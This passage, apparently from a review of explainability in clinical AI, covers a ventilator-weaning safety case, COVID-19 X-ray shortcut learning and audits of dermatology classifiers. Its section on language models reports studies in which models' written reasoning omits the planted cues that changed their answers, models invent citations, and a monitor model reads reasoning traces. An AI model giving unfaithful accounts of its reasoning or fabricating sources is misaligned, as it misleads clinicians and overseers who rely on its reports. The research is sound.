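Three of the 15 most harmful records for the test patient came from failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore kept the network trained without records of failed extubations. The evidence for this choice is weak because it comes from one test patient. Three in 15 would also be unsurprising if about a fifth of the training patients had failed extubation, which is within the published range. The medical reason for leaving these patients out is more convincing than the calculation. An assessor would still want to know how the finished network performs on patients whose extubation failed, since the requirement is meant to protect them.

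### Reading the network's ranking

To validate the network, the researchers ranked its inputs by their average DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset. Sedation level came first, followed by oxygen concentration, ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with a published weaning checklist and with the clinicians they consulted, and they took this as evidence that the network had learned a valid clinical association.

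A less favourable reading of the same ranking is that the network may be partly repeating a decision staff have already begun to make, much as the first Epic sepsis model did when it used antibiotics as an input. Staff choose the ventilator mode, the oxygen concentration and at least one of the two pressures, and they change these settings when they think a patient is improving. An assessor could check for this repetition by testing the network only on patients whose settings had not yet changed. Average scores can also hide a problem in a small group. For example, ethnicity could score near zero overall and still matter a great deal for 2% of patients.

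Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals to test robustness. For the patient in the earlier counterfactual example, the network gave a score of 0.93 for continued ventilation, and a search program found three sets of changes that brought it below 0.5. The smallest sets contained five changes, so no single change in them was enough to reverse the prediction. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient cannot establish robustness. The search also does not rule out a smaller set. All three sets included a successful breathing trial, so an assessor should check what happens if a nurse enters that one result by mistake.

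### Where the explanations enter the argument

Jia and colleagues assembled this evidence into a partial safety case.

| Claim | Evidence in the study | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | All of it |
| The choice of model weighs accuracy against explainability | AUCs of six types of model | Other readable models |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential records | Reasons for the other training choices |
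| The software is correctly built | None | All of it |
| The model performs well | AUC | Calibration and timing |
| The model has learned a valid clinical association | Ranking of inputs, checked against literature and by clinicians | A test of whether it repeats staff decisions |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Many more patients |

The researchers marked the data, the software, the training choices and robustness as unfinished. Because the case is set out claim by claim, readers can also see the other gaps. The most important is in the evidence for the top claim, which is about timeliness. The AUC measures only ranking, so the case contains no direct evidence of how many hours too early or too late the network's predictions would be.

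Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient. They say their evidence does not justify using the network on patients and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They also accept that an explanation only describes a model and cannot show that the model behaves correctly, and they leave that judgement to clinicians. This works if clinicians look for reasons to reject the model, but if they only confirm that the ranking looks sensible, the safety case shows only that the model is plausible.

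*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025), a more recent framework, lists checks that a development team should finish before clinical evaluation, including tests of the explanations themselves. Removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest should change the prediction substantially, and nearly identical patients should get similar explanations. The team should also test the model's calibration, uncertainty, handling of missing data and performance in subgroups. Nobody has yet shown that the framework prevents faults, but the York safety case would be stronger with these checks. For example, the safety case gives reasons for choosing DeepLIFT but includes no test of whether DeepLIFT described this network faithfully.

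### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks had learned something other than signs of the disease. The usual training data combined 408 images of COVID-19 from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images without it from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

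The researchers trained their own networks in the same way. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the datasets defined a case did not explain it.

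The external test showed that something was wrong, and explanations helped to identify it. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make images without COVID-19 resemble images with it, and vice versa. This network changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it often added or removed side markers too.

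An experiment confirmed the suspicion. Pasting in a side marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and pasting in one typical of the other images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This is much better evidence than a heat map because it directly measures how the network's prediction changes when the marker changes.

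DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation should be required before clinical use. Their results support a weaker claim, because the external test exposed the failure and a careful reader of the data description could have predicted it. But the paper also gives a good reason not to rely on external tests alone. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

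Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it in patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model for clinical use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to a particular kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate images with and without COVID-19 better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method doesn't require an explanation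 of the finished model, but it finds only shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

### An audit with generated images

A heat map can highlight a side marker but cannot show that a whole photograph is too dark. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. For each photograph, a generative model produced altered versions that a classifier would rate as more or less likely to be melanoma. Dermatologists compared the versions and described what had changed.

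The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use and partly on features with no medical relevance. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, one or more classifiers responded to hair or to pinkness of the surrounding skin. Darker images and cooler colours influenced another. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that such an audit would let developers correct the association with hair.

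*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar approach at Google, in which a panel from several disciplines interprets the generated images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, which applies the method to pathology, warns that heat maps can lead people to overestimate a model because they tend to see what they expect. Generated images reduce this problem by showing the change itself. But if the generator makes the skin pinker and the mole darker at the same time, the physician cannot tell which change affected the classifier. To find out, someone has to alter each feature separately, as the COVID-19 researchers did with the side markers.

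### Cues that nobody suspected

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. The COVID-19 researchers had good reasons to suspect one before they drew any heat maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help when the assessor does not already suspect one.

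Researchers planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, linking each cue to one answer. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They classed a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the linked one for more than 85% of them, and as sound if this happened for fewer than 10%. They therefore knew which explanations should have revealed a fault.

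When the tag was present, heat maps from the faulty networks highlighted it, but an assessor who examined only images without the tag would not see this sign of the fault. The maps did differ from those of a sound network. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two sets of maps averaged 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four heat-map methods, which is weak on a scale where 1 means identical. But in practice an assessor has no sound version of the model for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

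The maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged images to networks that did not depend on the tag, the maps still partly highlighted it. An assessor who saw such a map could reject a good model.

In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives their median ratings of the faulty classifier.

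| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty classifier, but unwarned participants did not clearly reject it with any explanation method. Warned participants rejected it only when they saw scores for named concepts, which measure how much the classifier depends on a feature that someone has chosen to test. Seeing influential training images did not help warned participants tell the faulty classifier from the sound one, and they rated both 3.

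A test on dog breeds is an imperfect substitute for one in medicine, because a radiologist might notice an odd feature that these participants missed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, proposing another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues and arguing that some may. Neither paper tested the audit with generated images, which may do better because the generator can change a feature nobody has thought to name. A fair test would plant faults in medical classifiers and count how many physicians found.

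### After deployment

Jia and colleagues recommend producing new explanations whenever developers update a model, because the old ones describe the old version. Bakumenko and colleagues advise developers to prepare for monitoring by recording the model's inputs, predictions and outcomes, and by tracking accuracy, calibration and changes in the data.

Explanations can help staff trace a shift in the average risk estimate to one input, but staff still need outcome data to tell whether the model is out of date. If a new laboratory analyser read slightly high, the share of ward patients with "high" lactate might rise from 20% to 30%. With fast breathing still at 25% and independent of lactate, the invented model's average risk estimate would rise from 9.0% to 10.4%. Average feature attributions would show that the rise came from lactate. But if a new treatment halved the number of patients who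 deteriorated, the model's formula and inputs would stay the same, so every attribution would too.

Explanations are more directly useful after an accident. Suppose a patient with fast breathing died on the ward after the model gave a 10% risk, and the records show that the software had treated a missing lactate result as normal. Investigators could enter the true result and find that the estimate would have been 40%, above the hospital's 30% threshold for intensive care. They need a faithful description of the calculation, and they have time to obtain one. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends counterfactuals for this kind of review, provided the changes are physiologically possible. The hospital must also have kept the inputs and the version of the model in use that day.

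### Clean and suspicious explanations

An assessor can infer more from an explanation if she knows what to look for. Suppose that one model in five relies on a spurious cue, and that a sound model's explanations look suspicious 20% of the time. Suppose also that a faulty model's explanations look suspicious 90% of the time if the assessor is looking for the right cue, but only 40% if nobody suspects it. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Adebayo and colleagues found.

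| | Chance that the model is faulty after a clean explanation | Chance after a suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor looks for the right cue | 3% | 53% |
| Nobody suspects the cue | 16% | 33% |

If nobody suspects the cue, a clean explanation lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 16%. The assessor may conclude that she found no sign of the faults she looked for in the cases she examined, and the safety case should contain no stronger claim. For a COVID-19 detector, she could report that side markers and image edges had no measurable effect in 500 images from three hospitals, but this would not establish that the detector relies on signs of disease in the lungs.

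A suspicious explanation justifies testing the model but not rejecting it immediately, because even in the better case almost half of the suspicious models are sound. The assessor can change only the suspected feature, measure the effect on the output, and compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size. If the output changes much more than it does after the random changes, the developer has a specific fault to repair. Otherwise, the assessor can dismiss that suspicion but still needs results from hospitals that imaged patients with and without the disease on the same machines.

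## Reasons written by language models

An assessor who wants to know why a conventional risk model gave a patient a 40% risk has to run a separate explanation procedure. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, gives reasons without one. It is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a description of a patient, it can continue with a diagnosis and a fluent paragraph supporting it. That paragraph might help a product meet the FDA's independent-review criterion, but the clinician still needs to know what the paragraph is evidence of.

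### Sources, reasoning and justification

For the patient with high lactate and fast breathing, a language model might cite a sepsis guideline, work through the findings step by step, or state a risk and then justify it. Each new token depends on the text before it, so written reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer.

Many current models produce a long reasoning trace followed by a shorter response. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that providers of the most advanced systems withhold the full trace. Clinicians therefore often can't tell whether the reasons on the screen come from the trace or are a new account that the model wrote after reaching its answer.

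The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Part of the answer | How to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cited source | Open it, find the passage and compare it with the claim | One to several minutes per source |
| Chain of reasoning before the answer | Change a fact, run the model again, and see whether the reasoning and the answer change together | Minutes for one patient; a proper test needs hundreds of cases |
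| Justification after the answer | Compare each stated fact with the patient and the record, then judge whether the conclusion follows | Seconds per fact, plus the judgement |

Explanations also take time to read. In a radiology experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*), which takes about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Full reasoning traces are much longer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports median lengths from 827 to 3,818 tokens for different models, or roughly 2.5 to 12 minutes of reading. Even 2.5 minutes is longer than the Copenhagen dispatchers took, on average, to recognise a cardiac arrest. In an emergency, a clinician can confirm one or two facts about the patient but can't read a trace or look up a guideline.

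### Testing reasons with a planted cue

Researchers usually test whether stated reasons are faithful in four steps:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changed to B.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

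If a cue changes 100 of a model's answers and 25 of the explanations for them mention the cue, the mention rate is 25%. The remaining 75 give other reasons for answers that the cue produced. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models.

Young tested 12 models on 498 general and scientific questions, with added cues that suggested an answer. The cues changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of cue, and was 79.4% for a supposed leak of the answer key but 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

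Such percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen's, probably because Young's study used more explicit cues and a broader criterion. The model may also have changed between the studies. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. It is therefore safer to compare models within one study than across studies.

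The difference between traces and final answers is too large to dismiss in this way. In a simpler keyword search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero, so a clinician who saw only that model's final answers would have had no sign of the cue.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint that influenced the answer, because any short account leaves out some influences and an omission is not a false statement. This is a fair objection to calling every explanation with such an omission unfaithful. But a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer would still want to know if it came from a stray remark in the notes.

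### The same test on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi et al., 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. When given a hint that pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

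Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that corresponded to steps in the model's reasoning. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, so they infer that the stated steps often did not drive it. However, examination questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could lose one and still give the same answer. The test with planted hints gives better evidence because only the hint changed.

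Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of misleading cue on 8,627 medical questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they measured how often the visible response did not mention the cue, whether or not the answer was wrong.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
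|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, resisted fabricated evidence best but still chose the asserted wrong option about half the time. Attributing the assertion to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, while attributing it to the patient added only 4 points. In a hospital, a colleague's mistaken note may therefore be more dangerous than a patient's mistaken belief. Staff sometimes copy a wrong diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history.

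Linzmayer and Elhadad then examined 40 traces from the smallest model that never mentioned the cue but ended in the wrong answer. They cut each trace at successive points, attached the first part to the original question without the cue, and had the model complete each partial trace 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. The wrong answer typically became as likely as not about 35% of the way through the trace with fabricated evidence, and about 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. The written steps did influence the answer, as defenders of such reasoning would expect, but a reader could not have traced their bias to the cue.

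Another model can screen for answers that a cue has corrupted. Given gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning traces and a description of the warning signs, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 78% of these answers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Given only the visible responses, it never flagged more than 32%. The description was written using the same data, so results on new cases may be worse. A hospital could run such a monitor without taking up clinicians' time, but it would need a product that exposes the reasoning trace.

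### Whether cited sources support the claims

A citation can be wrong because the source doesn't exist, because the software misreports it, or because the source is real and correctly quoted but irrelevant to the recommendation. In an early test using questions about hip and knee replacement, *ChatGPT is an Unreliable Source of Peer-Reviewed Information* found only 39 of 109 cited sources accurate. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) also describes earlier models as often inventing or misattributing references on orthopaedic guidelines.

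*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a newer paper, found some of the same faults in professional-looking updates to cancer guidelines drafted by GPT and Gemini. GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from real ones 15 times. In the lymphoma drafts, GPT reported 16 of 26 specific trial results correctly and Gemini 20 of 23. Both also described modest benefits as "practice-changing", an overstatement that a doctor would miss by checking only that the cited paper exists.

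Developers can reduce the problem with retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of trusted documents and gives the relevant passages to the model. The sources are then real, but the answer can still misstate them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes splitting each answer into single claims and checking each one against the documents. If the ward's protocol says to repeat a lactate test within two hours and the answer says six, such a check should find the mismatch before the nurse sees the answer.

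Until software does this reliably, citations may make physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, those who judged that a citation supported wrong advice rejected that advice far less often than the others did.

### Clinicians who read the reasons

Clinicians can still follow wrong advice from language models after being trained to use them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians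 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If all the harm occurred in the three flawed cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial doesn't show whether the written reasons increased or reduced the harm, because no group saw a diagnosis without reasons.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no support, with a GPT-4 diagnosis and little or no explanation, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without support and 7.2 points more than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

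The researchers concluded that reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with reasoning, 25.0% to 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, and 63.3% to 80.0% when its diagnosis headed a list. Part of the gain over the plain diagnosis may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning made no significant difference in the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every group. However, that comparison left out many cases in which support could have helped most.

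A newer experiment found less benefit for clinicians. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on images of skin disease. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with only the model's prediction, and that explanations from a language model improved their accuracy least. With written explanations, members of the public did about 13% better when the AI was right and about 21% worse when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

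Wrong advice with a convincing rationale did not lower the physicians' accuracy overall. They deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, especially if the suggestion came with a written explanation. This is compatible with the clinical study mentioned earlier, in which participants performed better when they saw the advice first, since deferring to a system that is usually right raises average accuracy.

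Physicians' opinions are again a poor guide. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis, and the group rated a marked image with a written report above the other formats, yet half of them trusted false diagnoses. More reasoning may not make up for bad advice either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that model output helped less experienced physicians, but that biased output sharply reduced this gain and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

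Warning physicians that an answer may be unreliable seems more useful than giving them more reasons to believe it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light directs attention to doubtful cases, but it could show green for a wrong answer if all three models make the same mistake.

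### Checking the claims instead of the model

The earlier defence of the insulin explanations, that clinicians need sound reasons more than an account of the calculation, also applies to reasons written by language models. Suppose the software reports that the patient's lactate has doubled since 08:00 and that nobody has recorded urine output since 09:00. A nurse can confirm both facts from the chart, and the doctor can decide whether they justify a senior review. The software has helped by collecting the facts from a long record.

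This defence suits language models better than feature attributions, because prose can state a checkable claim about the patient rather than the model. It also fits what some doctors already do. US and Dutch physicians in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking answers against their own knowledge, asking the model further questions and examining its references. Some of these checks are weak because they test plausibility. For example, one doctor judged whether an answer was usable partly by whether "it looks right".

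Checking the facts in a model's answer can't reveal a fact the answer left out. If it omits the seizure that raised the patient's lactate, every sentence may be true and the conclusion still wrong. The chart may also contain errors. If a wrong diagnosis has been copied forward from earlier notes, a doctor who checks the chart will find it there, and has to go back to the original test result to discover the mistake.

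Relying on doctors to check a model's output is hardest to defend under time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. The available timings don't show how long doctors spend checking. A 2024 trial of GPT-4 described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recorded 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most randomised trials also use static written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, so they can't show how much a doctor would verify while a patient deteriorates.

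### Whether the stated risks are sound

A language model can write a probability such as "40%", but ordinary text training doesn't ensure that the figure is well calibrated. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* describes older comparisons on hospital records in which GPT models ranked patients less accurately than conventional models trained on local data.

*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* examined calibration on sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia data. The language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a patient who stays well, the squared difference is 0.98 if the predicted risk was 99% and 0.16 if it was 40%. The raw probabilities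 had very poor Brier scores. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match observed outcomes, the scores became comparable to those of the best unadjusted conventional models.

A language model's risk estimates can be fairly well calibrated without adjustment. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a model's estimates of the risk of a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain after a burst aneurysm. The published calibration figures imply that a stated risk of 40% corresponded to an actual risk of about 40% in the first phase of the illness and about 32% in the third. However, the estimates did not separate high-risk from low-risk patients very well. Their Brier scores, from 0.183 to 0.189, were only slightly better than the 0.21 obtained by giving every patient the average risk of about 30%.

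A hospital could use its own outcome data to correct a model's poorly calibrated risk estimates, but this would not change the model's written explanations. If the model writes that a patient is almost certain to deteriorate and gives a risk of 95%, and the correction lowers the risk to 40%, the text on the screen will still say that deterioration is almost certain. The hospital could have the model rewrite the text to fit the new figure, but the model would then be writing reasons to justify an answer already given.
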